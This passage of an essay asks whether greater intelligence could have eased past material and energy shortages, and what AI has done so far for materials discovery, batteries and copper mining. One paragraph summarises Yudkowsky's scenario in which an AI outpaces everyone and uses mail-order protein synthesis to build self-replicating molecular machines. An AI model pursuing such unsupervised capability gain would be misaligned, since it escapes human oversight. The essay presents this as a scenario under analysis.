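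The objection is right about cakes and steel. But as Couix points out, it sets a limit only if the products stay the same in kind. In *Georgescu-Roegen versus Solow/Stiglitz*, Stiglitz (1997) replied that economists measure output by the value of its services, not in physical units. For example, modern calculators weighing a few ounces had replaced many pounds of calculating machinery. Like Solow, he added that the models were meant only for the next several decades. At 3% growth, an economy doubles two or three times in 50 to 60 years, so the models offer little support for a dozen doublings.

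Georgescu-Roegen's physics had flaws too. Heat engines can turn only part of their heat into work, and he treated this as a limit on technology in general. Couix objects that even an oil well does not fit this description, because the oil is not converted from the energy that drillers spend to reach it.

Georgescu-Roegen's more serious mistake was to believe that matter degrades irreversibly, as energy does, which he proposed as a fourth law of thermodynamics. Complete recycling would then be impossible, and even an economy that had stopped growing would eventually run out of materials. Ayres (1999), in *The second law, the fourth law, recycling and limits to growth*, showed that thermodynamics contains no such limit. With an outside source of useful energy, such as the Sun, and a large stockpile of inactive materials, an industrial society could recycle everything indefinitely. The formula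 for separating copper is consistent with this, because it gives a finite energy requirement for any concentration above zero.

Georgescu-Roegen knew that the Earth receives sunlight, although some critics have also accused him of forgetting it. Jackson (2018), in *How the light gets in*, quotes him as writing that all the Earth's natural resources were worth no more than "a few days of sunlight". He was concerned that sunlight arrives thinly spread, so collecting it takes materials and equipment.

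Couix concluded that neither side had proved its case, but their positions moved closer together over time. In 2009 Solow wrote that it was more realistic to think about switching to renewable energy than about stretching a finite stock forever. Daly, in *Terrestrial and Solar Resources in a Steady State Economy*, described sunlight as practically infinite in total but limited in how fast it arrives. Both views lead to an economy that eventually runs on a fixed flow of energy, but they leave open whether the value of its output could keep growing.

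### Can value grow while energy use stays flat?

Furse (2025), in *Are there biophysical limits to technical change?*, splits output per worker into three factors:

output per worker = energy per worker × efficiency × value per unit of useful work

Energy per worker stops growing if energy use and the workforce are constant. Efficiency, the share of energy that becomes useful heat, light or motion, cannot exceed 100%. Any further productivity growth then has to come from the value people get from each unit of useful work. Furse expects productivity growth to keep slowing, but that forecast partly assumes that output rises in proportion to useful work, which is the point in dispute.

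Murphy makes the best argument against endless growth in value. Suppose physical goods make up half the economy when energy use stops growing, and the economy keeps growing tenfold per century. Physical goods would be only 5% of the economy after 100 years and 0.5% after 200. Food and energy would become almost free relative to incomes, even though everyone still needed them and nobody could produce more. Murphy finds this absurd, because one person could buy up the whole supply and raise the price. He concludes that physical goods must keep some minimum share of spending, which limits the size of the whole economy. If that minimum were 25%, the economy in this example could only double.

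Murphy is probably right that the price would rise, but that does not imply his cap. Suppose physical goods stay at 25% of spending while their quantity is fixed and the quantity of services grows tenfold. Physical goods become ten times as expensive relative to services. Real output, adjusted in the usual way for that price change, would grow about 5.6-fold and could keep growing. This example assumes an elasticity of substitution of one. Murphy's cap requires an elasticity below one, with physical goods taking a growing share of spending.

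History doesn't settle which case would apply. Food has taken a shrinking share of household budgets as people have become richer, which seems to support the case for growth in value. But farmers were producing much more food throughout that time, so the trend is weak evidence of what people would pay if the supply were fixed. The share of American income spent on fossil fuel rose when fuel became scarce in the 1970s, which is consistent with Murphy's argument, though engineers then found ways to use less.

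The case for continued growth is strongest for things whose value depends on how people arrange matter and energy rather than on how much they use. An effective medicine can contain the same number of atoms as a useless one, and a good film takes no more electricity to show than a bad one. Furse's own data provide some evidence for this. Energy delivered per worker worldwide has been roughly stable since the 1970s, yet output per worker has about doubled. Gains in efficiency and in value per unit of useful work must account for the difference.

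Total energy use still rose over that period because there were more workers. Jackson makes a similar point about carbon dioxide. Emissions per dollar of world output fell by 35% in half a century, but output grew fivefold, so emissions more than tripled. Growth used more fuel despite greater efficiency, but this does not rule out that value could have grown with flat fuel use.

Such growth has been slow. Murphy found that energy use per dollar of world output has fallen by about 1% a year. Abbot and Malani (2025), in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, similarly calculated that past productivity growth could support economic and population growth totalling 1.2% a year. At that rate, an economy doubles in about 58 years. If AI did not speed up productivity growth, an economy with flat energy use could keep growing for a long time, but it could not take off.

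AI could increase the rate most in computing. With the same energy, chips near Landauer's limit would do about 3 million times as many operations, and Davidson and colleagues guess that better software could make each operation roughly 10 trillion times more useful. Their range for software runs from a billion to a hundred thousand trillion times, so the figure is highly speculative. How much this would add to the value of output depends on what people, or the machines' owners, would pay for more computing when they already had a great deal of it, and nobody has data on that.

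## Would greater intelligence have loosened past constraints sooner?

The argument from history assumes that people would have overcome scarcity sooner if they had been more intelligent. To check this, we can ask of each past shortage when people recognised the need, when the necessary science existed, when someone first succeeded in a laboratory or trial, and when large-scale supply began.

The delay between a need arising and supply meeting it can have four kinds of cause: thinking time, experiments, waiting for another technology, and a lack of money, demand or legal permission. Thinking time is the part people could have saved by having the right idea sooner with the same evidence and equipment.

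### Nitrogen fertiliser

Crops can't use nitrogen as it occurs in air and need it in a compound such as ammonia or nitrate. In his 1898 *Address of the President before the British Association*, the chemist William Crookes warned that the world's wheat eaters would outgrow the available farmland by 1931. Higher yields would then require another 12 million tons of nitrate a year, ten times what Chile, the main source, exported. Crookes estimated that the Chilean deposits would last no more than four years at that rate. He expected chemists to prevent a famine by capturing nitrogen from the air.

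Chemists had tried for a century to combine nitrogen and hydrogen into ammonia without understanding that ammonia forms and breaks apart at the same time. In the 1880s they worked out how temperature and pressure set the balance between the two reactions. Johnson (2022) concludes in *Making Ammonia* that nobody could have tackled the problem on the right principles before the 1890s.

Several of the following years were lost to mistakes. In 1900 Wilhelm Ostwald, a leading chemist, thought he had made ammonia with an iron catalyst (a substance that speeds up a reaction). Carl Bosch, a young chemist at the German company BASF, showed that the nitrogen had come from the iron. In 1905 Fritz Haber found only 0.012% ammonia in his gas mixture at about 1,000°C, a yield that looked hopeless. Haber knew that higher pressure would help, but the equipment was difficult and he put off trying it until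 a rival, Walther Nernst, criticised his results. By July 1909 he and Robert Le Rossignol had a working laboratory apparatus. A better reasoner could plausibly have saved a few of those years.

Scaling up depended much more on experiments. Haber's best catalyst was osmium, but the world's supply was only a few kilograms, according to *The development of the chemical high pressure method* (Bosch, 1932). BASF therefore ran 24 test reactors day and night for years, and its chemists carried out about 20,000 tests. By Johnson's account they could test 50 to 100 materials a week, so 20,000 would have taken four to eight years. They found a usable catalyst, iron again, long before the testing ended. Haber wrote to BASF in 1910 that they had tried pure iron hundreds of times, and that it finally worked when impure.

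The reactor also failed unexpectedly, when the first two steel tubes burst after 80 hours. Bosch at first suspected nitrogen, because the published literature described a brittle compound of nitrogen and iron. Analysis of the burst tubes showed that hydrogen had entered the steel and destroyed its structure. Bosch then lined the tubes with soft steel and drilled holes in the outer wall to let the hydrogen escape. He had started out as a metallurgist, and he recalled that chemical engineers hardly knew the method of analysis that revealed the cause. A mind that knew every field would also have known the method, but it would still have needed a damaged tube to examine.

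BASF's *Who we are* dates the opening of the first plant to 9 September 1913, only fifteen years after Crookes's warning and eighteen years before his deadline.

Johnson reports that the number of working chemists grew from about 200 in 1800 to about 6,000 by 1895. This growth fits the view that brainpower had been scarce, but the chemists also needed laboratories and salaries, which sales of synthetic dyes helped pay for in Germany.

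### Aluminium

Aluminium is the most common metal in the Earth's crust, yet the world produced only 3.6 tons of it in 1884, according to ExplorePAHistory. Aluminium binds so tightly to oxygen that the charcoal and coke used to smelt iron cannot separate the two at ordinary furnace temperatures.

Robert Bunsen and Henri Sainte-Claire Deville both reported using an electric current to make a little aluminium in 1854, within a week of each other, according to the magazine Distillations. Neither could turn the method into an industry, because batteries were the only source of current and, as Total Materia notes, they cost too much to run. Deville switched to a chemical process that used sodium.

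Practical dynamos, which turn motion into electricity, arrived in the 1870s. In 1886 Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France, both in their early twenties, independently found the process smelters still use to make aluminium. They dissolved aluminium oxide in a molten mineral called cryolite and passed a current through it. The Science History Institute's *Paul Héroult and Charles M. Hall* reports that the price of aluminium had already fallen from $12 to $4 a pound in the early 1880s. Hall's process cut it to $2, and then to 30 cents after his company began using hydroelectric power at Niagara Falls.

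Craig, in a history of the metal, calls the process a direct application of the new dynamos. That is true of the industry, and Héroult did experiment with a dynamo. But Hall made his discovery with batteries, so someone with the same idea could have built the same cell in the 1850s. It would have been little use for making cheap metal, since Hall's laboratory process used acid and, according to the American Chemical Society's *Production of Aluminum*, about a pound of zinc for each ounce of aluminium.

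More intelligence could have brought the discovery forward by about thirty years, but large-scale supply by only ten or fifteen, because it had to wait for good dynamos. Near-simultaneous discoveries in both 1854 and 1886 also suggest that once the ingredients were there, it didn't take a unique genius to combine them.

### Shale gas

Shale is a dense rock that holds natural gas in pores too small for it to flow out easily. People in Fredonia, New York, were lighting buildings with shale gas in the 1820s, and oil companies began cracking rock with high-pressure fluid in the late 1940s. Companies had little reason to use this method on shale while ordinary gas was cheap. That changed with the American gas shortages of the 1970s, which federal price controls had helped cause. The government then funded research on shale and introduced a tax credit for gas from rock that doesn't release it easily.

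Mitchell Energy, a Texas company, drilled its first well in the Barnett Shale in 1981 but could not make the field profitable for the next seventeen years. Its engineers cracked the rock with an expensive gel, because they expected plain water to make the clay in the shale swell and block the gas. In 1997 one of them, Nick Steinsberger, noticed that an accidentally watery batch of gel worked quite well. The following year he succeeded with a much cheaper fluid that was nearly all water. After 2002 companies combined it with horizontal drilling, which other parts of the industry had developed in the meantime. Shale's share of American gas production rose from about 2% in 2000 to more than 20% in 2010.

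This is one of the best cases for the value of intelligence, because the important idea was simple, needed no new equipment, and had been delayed by a mistaken belief. A superintelligence might have doubted that belief in 1981. But the rock was more than two kilometres underground, so the only convincing test was to drill a well, crack the rock and watch the gas flow for months.

Knowledge of how to extract shale gas also spread much more easily than production did. France banned hydraulic fracturing in 2011, and most of the world's shale gas still comes from the United States, which already had drilling crews, pipelines and landowners who could sell the rights to the gas beneath their land.

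### Solar cells

Edmond Becquerel discovered in 1839 that light can produce an electric current, and Charles Fritts built a selenium cell in 1883 that converted about 1% of sunlight. Engineers could design better cells only after physicists had worked out the quantum theory of semiconductors, mostly in the 1930s. Bell Laboratories demonstrated a silicon cell that was about 6% efficient in 1954.

Solar cells were invented well before there was much need for them. Satellites used them from 1958, but few people wanted such expensive electricity on the ground until the oil shock of 1973. Solar power didn't supply 1% of the world's electricity until about 2015. In today's money, panels cost roughly $100 per watt in the mid-1970s, and their price has since fallen by more than 99%.

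That fall came from several improvements rather than a single idea. Manufacturers made silicon more cheaply, cut it into thinner slices, wasted less of it and built larger factories. They could afford this because Japan and Germany subsidised buyers and China later financed production on a huge scale.

Greater intelligence could have worked out some of the improvements sooner, but many were known for years before manufacturers adopted them. In 1989, researchers in Australia reported a solar cell design known as PERC, which reflects unused light back through the silicon. It became the industry standard only in the late 2010s, after manufacturers had found cheap ways to make it.

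### Gold, titanium and fusion

Successful inventions are a biased sample, so it helps to look at problems that nobody solved.

After the First World War, Haber tried to pay Germany's debts with gold from seawater. Published estimates suggested several milligrams of gold in each tonne of water, enough to be worth extracting. Haber's team analysed thousands of samples in the 1920s, found about a thousandth of what he had expected, and gave up. Later measurements are even lower, at roughly one gram in 100 million tonnes.

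A more intelligent Haber could have saved some years by checking the estimates first, but he could not have produced much gold. Separating a gram of gold from seawater takes very little energy in theory, but the difficulty is getting enough water to the equipment. In a year, a perfect filter one metre square in an ocean current flowing at a metre per second would process about 32 million tonnes of water and catch about a third of a gram of gold.

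Titanium is a harder case to judge because there may or may not be a cheap way to make it that nobody has thought of. It is strong, light and common, and the aircraft industry has wanted a cheap supply since the late 1940s. Producers still use the process that William Kroll developed around 1940, in which magnesium reacts with titanium chloride in a sealed vessel, one batch at a time over several days. Kroll expected electrolysis to replace it. But titanium melts at a temperature about 1,000°C higher than aluminium does, and the hot metal absorbs oxygen, which makes it brittle. In 2000 researchers at Cambridge reported a way to turn solid titanium oxide into metal with an electric current, and companies have been trying to make the method profitable ever since.

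Physicists understood the basic reactions behind fusion power by the end of the 1930s and began trying to control them in the 1950s. In 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got 3.15 megajoules from a fuel pellet hit with 2.05 megajoules of laser light, though the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. No fusion plant yet supplies power commercially.

Much of this delay came from the size of the experiments. Theorists often failed to predict how hot plasma would behave, and each new machine that could test their ideas took years to build. Politics added to the delay. Governments first proposed the giant reactor ITER in 1985, signed the agreement to build it in 2006, and are still building it. Better theory might have made some of the machines unnecessary, but nobody knows how many.

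### How much of the delay was thinking?

| Case | Need recognised | Science in place | First success | Large-scale supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen fertiliser | 1898 | about 1890 | 1909 | 1913 |
| Aluminium | 1850s | 1830s | 1854, 1886 | about 1890 |
| Shale gas | 1970s | 1940s | 1998 | about 2010 |
| Solar cells | 1973 | 1930s | 1954 | about 2015 |
| Gold from seawater | 1920 | before 1900 | none | none |
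| Cheaper titanium | about 1950 | uncertain | 2000 | none |
| Fusion power | 1950s | 1930s | 2022 | none |

For aluminium, the two dates of first success refer to making any metal with electricity and to finding the modern process.

The next table roughly breaks down the delay between need and supply in the four successful cases. The last column shows how long the delay would have been if thinking had taken no time and better-chosen experiments had halved the time spent experimenting.

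| Case | Delay | Thinking | Experiment | Other technology | Money, demand or law | Delay with better thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen fertiliser | 15 years | 30% | 45% | 5% | 20% | 7 years |
| Aluminium | 36 years | 30% | 10% | 50% | 10% | 23 years |
| Shale gas | 34 years | 20% | 30% | 20% | 30% | 22 years |
| Solar cells | 42 years | 20% | 20% | 10% | 50% | 29 years |

The percentages are judgements, and any of them could easily be wrong by 20 points. Thinking and experiment are especially hard to separate, because people resort to trial and error when they lack a theory. The causes also overlap. Mitchell's engineers, for example, were waiting for a good idea while the industry was waiting for better drilling. Still, the errors would have to be large for thinking to account for most of the delay in all four cases. On these figures, better thinking would have shortened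 the delays by about a third to a half.

This probably understates what a superintelligence could do, because the table's figures are based on it working on only one problem. Aluminium had to wait for the dynamo, which itself required new ideas. Michael Faraday discovered the principle in 1831, about forty years before practical machines appeared. If intelligence had also removed a third of the wait for other technology, aluminium's delay would have fallen from 36 years to about 17. During a takeoff, AI would work on every field at once, so this larger reduction is more relevant.

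The delay that better thinking could have shortened also depends on the starting date. For synthetic ammonia, it was a few years if counted from 1898, but most of a century if counted from the first attempts around 1800, when the main thing missing was a theory of chemical equilibrium. Greater intelligence might have made its largest difference in that earlier period, although farmers had much less need of synthetic ammonia while guano and Chilean nitrate were plentiful.

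### Returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggests thinking about such cases in terms of the "marginal returns to intelligence". Economists use the marginal return to labour or land to mean the extra output from one more unit. An air force with too few planes gains nothing from more pilots, and a project can likewise be limited by something other than intelligence. Amodei lists five such limits: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, the unpredictability of some systems, human constraints such as law, and the laws of physics.

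Amodei also describes signs that intelligence was the scarce input in biology. A few people make many of the discoveries, small projects with little funding often succeed, and discoveries could often have come years earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, for about 25 years before anyone realised that it could edit genes. Amodei guesses that AI could speed up such discoveries at least tenfold.

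Hall's aluminium cell and Steinsberger's watery fluid fit the last two signs well. The ammonia plant and cheap solar panels do not, because they took large teams, long testing and a lot of money. A tenfold speed-up is therefore plausible for some of the ideas behind material supply, but much less plausible for the supply itself.

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, turned Amodei's question into a model. Research consists of many tasks, and progress depends on all of them, so the tasks that AI does not improve hold back the rest. Studies of how researchers' inputs combine suggest that in a typical field the elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.5. At that value, if AI becomes infinitely good at some tasks, the model's result simplifies to:

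speed-up = 1 / s²

Here s is the share of current research spending that goes to tasks AI does not improve. If s is two-thirds, progress becomes 2.25 times as fast. If s is half, progress becomes 4 times as fast, and if s is a tenth, 100 times as fast.

Jones expects the largest gains in fields such as pure mathematics, where nearly every task is cognitive, and modest gains in fields where experiments matter most. Research on mines, smelters and power plants mostly resembles the second kind. If a third of the spending in such a field goes on physical tests and trial plants that AI cannot improve, infinite intelligence makes progress 9 times as fast, a huge but finite change.

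The model measures progress for a given budget and leaves out waiting time. BASF could run 24 reactors at once, but it had to wait 80 hours to learn that a tube would fail after that long. Amodei makes the same point about biology. He thinks a century of progress in ten years is possible but is very sceptical that it could happen in one year, because some experiments have to follow others.

### Could a better mind need fewer experiments?

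Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, thinks people greatly underestimate how much a better mind could learn from little evidence. In his 2008 essay *That Alien Message*, he argued that a superintelligence watching a falling apple would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of video.

BASF ran about 20,000 tests in its search for an ammonia catalyst. Each pass-or-fail test can at best halve the number of remaining candidates, so fifteen perfect tests would be enough to pick one material out of 20,000 (2^15 = 32,768). The number of tests could therefore have been cut more than a thousandfold.

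Getting anywhere near fifteen tests, however, would require using each result to rule out thousands of other materials, and that takes a theory of how catalysts work. No such theory existed in 1909. Bosch said that his team had a broadly correct idea early on, but that it took many years of study and then-recent theoretical advances to explain why the mixtures worked. A superintelligence in 1909 would have had to develop much of quantum mechanics and then calculate how gases behave on a rough metal surface. Physicists had already collected some of the evidence for quantum mechanics, so this might have been possible, but nobody can say how many tests it would have saved.

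Yudkowsky's argument is stronger when applied to the present. A superintelligence today would start with quantum mechanics, fast computers and a century of published results, so it could replace many more experiments with calculation than Haber could. Calculation would help it less when the missing fact is about a particular place or object, such as how much gold is in the sea or how a certain layer of shale cracks.

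The AI researcher François Chollet doubts that intelligence can keep increasing in this way. In posts that the blog Noahpinion describes, he compares improving intelligence to making a ball rounder, where each further improvement matters less. If Chollet is right, there is a best possible use of any set of evidence, and a mind that has reached that limit can learn more only by collecting more evidence. Enormous gains over humans could still be possible, since he accepts that people are below the limit, and nobody knows how far below.

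### Do ideas get harder to find?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) compares research to fishing in a pond: discoveries get harder to make because the easy ones, like the easy fish, are caught first. In the 1950s, drug companies produced more than forty approved drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research. By the 2000s they produced less than one, though regulators had also begun to require more evidence. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, yet growth in crop yields slowed by 15%.

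Thorstad's most precise example comes from a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Chipmakers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but by the end they needed 18 times as much research effort to keep up that pace. Research productivity therefore halved about every ten years.

Thorstad uses this evidence to argue against the idea of AI improving itself at an ever faster rate. It is a serious objection to that idea, but a weaker one to a large one-time gain. Suppose research effort suddenly rose a thousandfold, or about ten doublings, and then stayed constant. That would be enough to offset a century of falling productivity. If productivity falls with progress rather than with time, the chip figures imply about 60 years of normal progress in the first year. After about 15 years, the industry would have made a century's worth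 of progress and its pace would be back to normal.

This calculation is generous because it assumes a thousand times as many laboratories and test machines, as well as a thousand times as much thinking, and ignores physical limits. But it shows that a dramatic burst of progress can occur despite diminishing returns.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes three scenarios that differ mainly in the returns from investing in more thinking. In the first, returns shrink so quickly that millions of copies of a genius achieve little more than one. In the second, AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy. In the third, an AI improves itself so quickly that it outpaces everyone else. For materials, the four successful cases are some evidence against the first scenario, because simple and valuable ideas went unnoticed for years even when capable people were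 looking for them. The cases don't help us choose between the other two scenarios, because none of the inventions made their inventors more intelligent.

### Would a superintelligence have taken another route?

All of these estimates assume that a superintelligence would have followed the path people took, only faster. Yudkowsky points out that a rational agent facing an obstacle looks for a way around it. In his third scenario, the AI gets around the wait for new chip factories by working out how proteins fold, emailing designs to laboratories that make them to order within days, and using the products to build molecular machines that can build others.

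The most serious objection to learning from past cases is that they include only the routes people found, and a greater intelligence might have found others sooner. Ammonia is an example of a problem with another route. Some bacteria make it from nitrogen in the air at ordinary temperatures, without a high-pressure steel tube. A superintelligence in 1898 might have tried to give wheat the same ability.

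But a different route has its own delays. To alter wheat in this way, someone would have needed to discover what genes are made of, develop tools to change them, and then grow the plants season after season. Chemists did try other routes at the time, including electric arcs that imitated lightning, but these used so much electricity that Haber's process displaced them. More than a century later, biologists understand the bacteria's method in detail, but nobody has yet bred wheat that can do the same. AI systems can now predict the structure of most proteins well, which is one step in Yudkowsky's scenario, but no molecular factories have followed. This is weak evidence, though, because these systems are narrow tools.

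The objection is strongest for titanium and fusion, where no good method is known and a clever alternative could make a large difference. It is weaker for solar panels, which were delayed mainly by the time it took to build factories and find buyers. Any method of large-scale supply would have to go through a similar stage, unless the new machines can copy themselves.

### The inventions nobody made

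Hindsight distorts the cases in two opposite directions. People remember solved problems, so a list of famous inventions makes it look as if a good idea can end any shortage. Seawater gold, titanium and fusion only partly correct for this, because they are famous failures. A fair sample would start with everything that was scarce at some date, such as 1900, and trace what happened to each item.

The other distortion hides the value of intelligence, because nobody can list the inventions that people had the materials to make but never thought of. Hall's cell needed only batteries, cryolite and aluminium oxide. Chemists had all three in 1854 but took another 32 years to find the cell. If nobody had found it yet, aluminium would look much as titanium does now, a common metal that is expensive because of its chemistry.

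## What AI has so far done for materials, mining and energy

Past shortages give only indirect evidence of what greater intelligence would do for supply. Laboratories and mining companies now use AI to look for new materials and ore, so we can also check its effect directly. A new material is typically predicted, then made in a laboratory, then produced in a pilot plant, and finally sold. Most of AI's results so far are predictions and laboratory samples. The best-known copper deposit that AI has helped explore should yield its first metal in the early 2030s.

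### Predicted materials

In 2023 Google DeepMind's GNoME system predicted 2.2 million new crystals, about 380,000 of them stable, according to *AI4X Roadmap* (2025). A crystal counts as stable here if its calculated energy is lower than that of any mixture of other known or predicted compounds that has the same elements in the same proportions. Such a crystal should not break down into those compounds, at least at absolute zero. Chemists still have to find a way to make it, which can take months.

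Most of the predicted crystals are very different from anything chemists have made. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) compared 5,000 of GNoME's crystals with 81,531 chemical formulas from the experimental record since 1980 and found no matches. Only 3.6% combined the same elements as a recorded compound. The 5,000 are a curated sample, so the full set may be less unusual. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) did find 17 GNoME crystals that chemists had recently made.

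*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) cites a critique by Cheetham and Seshadri, who found little evidence that GNoME's candidate crystals were new, credible and useful all at once.

The first large test came from A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, that mixes powders, heats them and identifies the products with X-rays. Its developers reported in 2023 that it had made 41 new compounds from 58 targets. Leeman and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the 41 was new. About two thirds were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds.

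Disorder is a common problem because the predictions give each element its own positions in the crystal, but in a hot furnace similar elements often swap places at random and stay mixed after the sample cools. Leeman and colleagues count the mixed version as a different material. A-Lab's developers later corrected their result to 36 successes from 57 targets. They still counted partly disordered versions as successes, and explained that the targets had been new to their prediction software.

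MatterGen, a Microsoft system that designs crystals to have requested properties, had a similar setback. Researchers made a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen that it had proposed, and the compound's stiffness was within 20% of the prediction, according to *Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals* (2025). But *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that the sample was disordered and that other chemists had already made the disordered form in 1971.

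Later researchers tried to choose their targets more carefully. Prein, O'Leary and colleagues (2025), in *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery*, trained a model to estimate whether a laboratory could make a given crystal. They started with 4.4 million predicted structures, narrowed them to about 500, and tried to make 24. Eight samples stuck to their crucibles, so nobody could analyse them. Seven of the other 16 matched their targets, but only one was completely new, and it made up 3.3% of its sample.

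Di Gianluca and colleagues tried to make 34 compounds that public databases list as stable or nearly stable by melting the ingredients together with an electric arc. Six formed the predicted structure. Three of these were new, two were already known, and one was closely related to a known compound. Ten other targets came out disordered.

| Test | Targets tried | Matches reported | New compounds among them |
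|---|---|---|---|
| A-Lab, after correction | 57 | 36 | none, according to Leeman and colleagues |
| Prein and colleagues | 24 | 7 | 1 |
| Di Gianluca and colleagues | 34 | 6 | 3 |
| Narayan and colleagues | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Gautier and colleagues | 16 | 15 | 15 |

The last two rows come from earlier studies that Di Gianluca and colleagues reviewed. Gautier and colleagues did far better than anyone else, possibly because they searched a single family of compounds that chemists already understood well. If so, better chemical knowledge, which a superintelligence might supply, could raise the success rate a great deal.

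Automation has made the laboratory work fairly quick. A-Lab got through its targets in 17 days, and Prein and colleagues finished their experiments in three days. A-Lab's pace is still only about 23 targets a week. BASF's chemists could test 50 to 100 catalysts a week before the First World War, though the comparison is a little unfair because A-Lab had to make and identify a different compound each time. At A-Lab's pace, one laboratory would need about 310 years to try all 380,000 of GNoME's stable crystals. A hundred laboratories could do it in about three years, and better predictions would shorten the list.

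None of this has eased a shortage yet. The three new compounds that Di Gianluca and colleagues made are between 63% and 93% platinum by weight, so they would be a poor way to save scarce metals. The researchers were testing predictions rather than looking for useful products. Even a useful compound would need a cheap manufacturing process and a buyer, which took about thirty years for the PERC solar cell.

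### Faster battery tests

AI has produced a clearer gain in battery research, where much of the delay comes from waiting for batteries to wear out. Charging a battery quickly tends to shorten its life, and researchers normally have to charge and drain it hundreds of times to learn by how much.

*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* describes how Attia and colleagues used machine learning to compare 224 ways of fast-charging a battery in 16 days. Testing every method until the batteries failed would have taken more than 500 days. One program predicted each battery's lifetime from its first charging cycles, and another used the results to choose which charging methods to test next. The researchers then checked the results with further tests.

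This is good evidence that intelligence can shorten experiments as well as choose them. With a good enough theory, BASF might likewise have used changes in the steel after the first few hours to predict that its reactor tubes would burst. Such predictions depend on early signs of damage and are most reliable when researchers have already watched many similar objects fail.

Attia's charging method got as far as laboratory tests on real batteries. It could reach the market more easily than a new material because it is a set of instructions and needs no new mine or factory. A battery that lasts longer also needs replacing less often, which saves lithium and other metals.

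New battery materials are further from practical use. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* also describes a robotic search for liquids that conduct electric charge well inside a battery. The researchers then had to build complete cells, because a liquid that conducts well may still make a bad battery. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) presents a newer version of A-Lab that works in a sealed glovebox, so it can make lithium compounds that air would spoil. AI agents based on language models help run it. It makes solid conductors that might eventually be used in batteries, but for now they are laboratory samples.

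### KoBold's copper deposit in Zambia

KoBold Metals, a Californian company whose backers include Bill Gates, Jeff Bezos and Sam Altman, uses AI to look for ore. Fortune (2024) reported that KoBold had discovered a copper deposit at Mingomba in northern Zambia. KoBold estimates that the deposit holds 247 million tonnes of ore with an average grade of 3.64%, about seven times the average at today's copper mines. That comes to 9 million tonnes of copper, or nearly five months of world mine output. Lester notes in *Mingomba* that nobody has published an independent report on the estimate that meets the mining industry's codes, although the New York Times saw an outside assessment that confirmed the scale.

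KoBold built on earlier drilling at the deposit. Lester recounts that an earlier owner drilled into it in the late 1990s. Between 2019 and 2021 the geologists Jon Stacey and Elijah Mwelwa drilled four more holes, each over 1,500 metres deep. Their results persuaded KoBold and other companies to bid for the project, and KoBold invested $150 million in 2022.

KoBold used AI to make better use of old data and to choose where to drill next. Its software combined a century of records into a three-dimensional map. In *The Mingomba High-Grade Copper Discovery*, Caers explains that machine learning then picked out a promising area using data from holes drilled since the 1950s. Geologists proposed several explanations for how the copper got there, and the team turned these into tens of thousands of possible models of the deposit.

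A planning program chose the holes that would best distinguish between the models. If half the models predict rich ore at some spot and the other half predict barren rock, drilling there rules out about half of them. Caers, a Stanford professor who helped develop the program, reports that about eight months of drilling were enough to assess the richest part of the deposit with confidence. This was probably faster than the usual method of drilling on a regular grid, but nobody drilled the same deposit both ways, so the amount of time saved is unknown.

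The AI could not replace the drilling. KoBold's president, Josh Goldman, told Mining For Zambia that the company carries out the same field activities as traditional explorers. A single hole at Mingomba takes three months and costs about $1 million when things go well, and defining the deposit requires dozens of them. By July 2025 KoBold had drilled more than 100,000 metres there, according to Zambia Monitor, enough for about 60 holes 1,700 metres deep. At Goldman's pace of three months per hole, five rigs would need three years to drill that many.

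KoBold's chief executive, Kurt House, told fDi Intelligence that the AI can predict the copper grade to within one percentage point, but only up to 100 metres from an existing measurement. Its uncertainty rises steeply farther away. Even a one-point error is large in rock that averages 3.64% copper.

KoBold broke ground on the mine in April 2026. According to KoBold Metals' *Breaking Ground at Mingomba* (2026), the first copper should come in the early 2030s, and the mine should eventually produce about 300,000 tonnes a year. That would add about 1.3% to world output. House had earlier hoped to start production by the end of the 2020s.

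Several problems could still delay the mine. Hill (2026) reports in *KoBold starts work on $2.3B Zambia copper mine* that KoBold started construction before finishing its engineering studies and has never built a mine. The ore lies about 1,700 metres down, near some of the wettest underground mines in the world, so the mine may need huge pumps. KoBold has also promised to send its copper out on a railway that does not exist yet.

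If production starts in 2032, that will be about ten years after KoBold invested, which is fast for a copper mine, but about 35 years after the drilling of the late 1990s.

### How long a mine takes

S&P Global publishes the most widely quoted figures on how long mines take to go from discovery to production. In *Mine development times*, Bonakdarpour, Hoffman and Rajan (2024) broke down the average time for 127 mines that opened between 2002 and 2023.

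| Phase | All mines | Copper mines | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration and studies | 11.9 years | 12.4 years | drilling, analysis, design and many permits |
| Decision to build | 1.5 years | 1.4 years | raising money and getting construction permits |
| Construction | 2.3 years | 2.4 years | building the mine and its processing plant |
| Total | 15.7 years | 16.2 years | |

The US mining industry's association, which has an interest in faster permits, supported the study and agreed its scope. But the basic finding is stable. *From Discovery to Delay* (Manalo, 2026), an update covering 232 projects, reports an average of 16 years. The 203 mines already operating had taken an average of 14 years, while the 29 still in development were expected to take almost 30.

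If AI halved the time for exploration and studies, the average copper mine would take about 10 years instead of 16. If it cut that phase to nothing, the mine would still take almost four years. Only part of that phase is thinking, and the data do not show how much. The rest includes drilling, laboratory tests on the ore, and waiting for officials.

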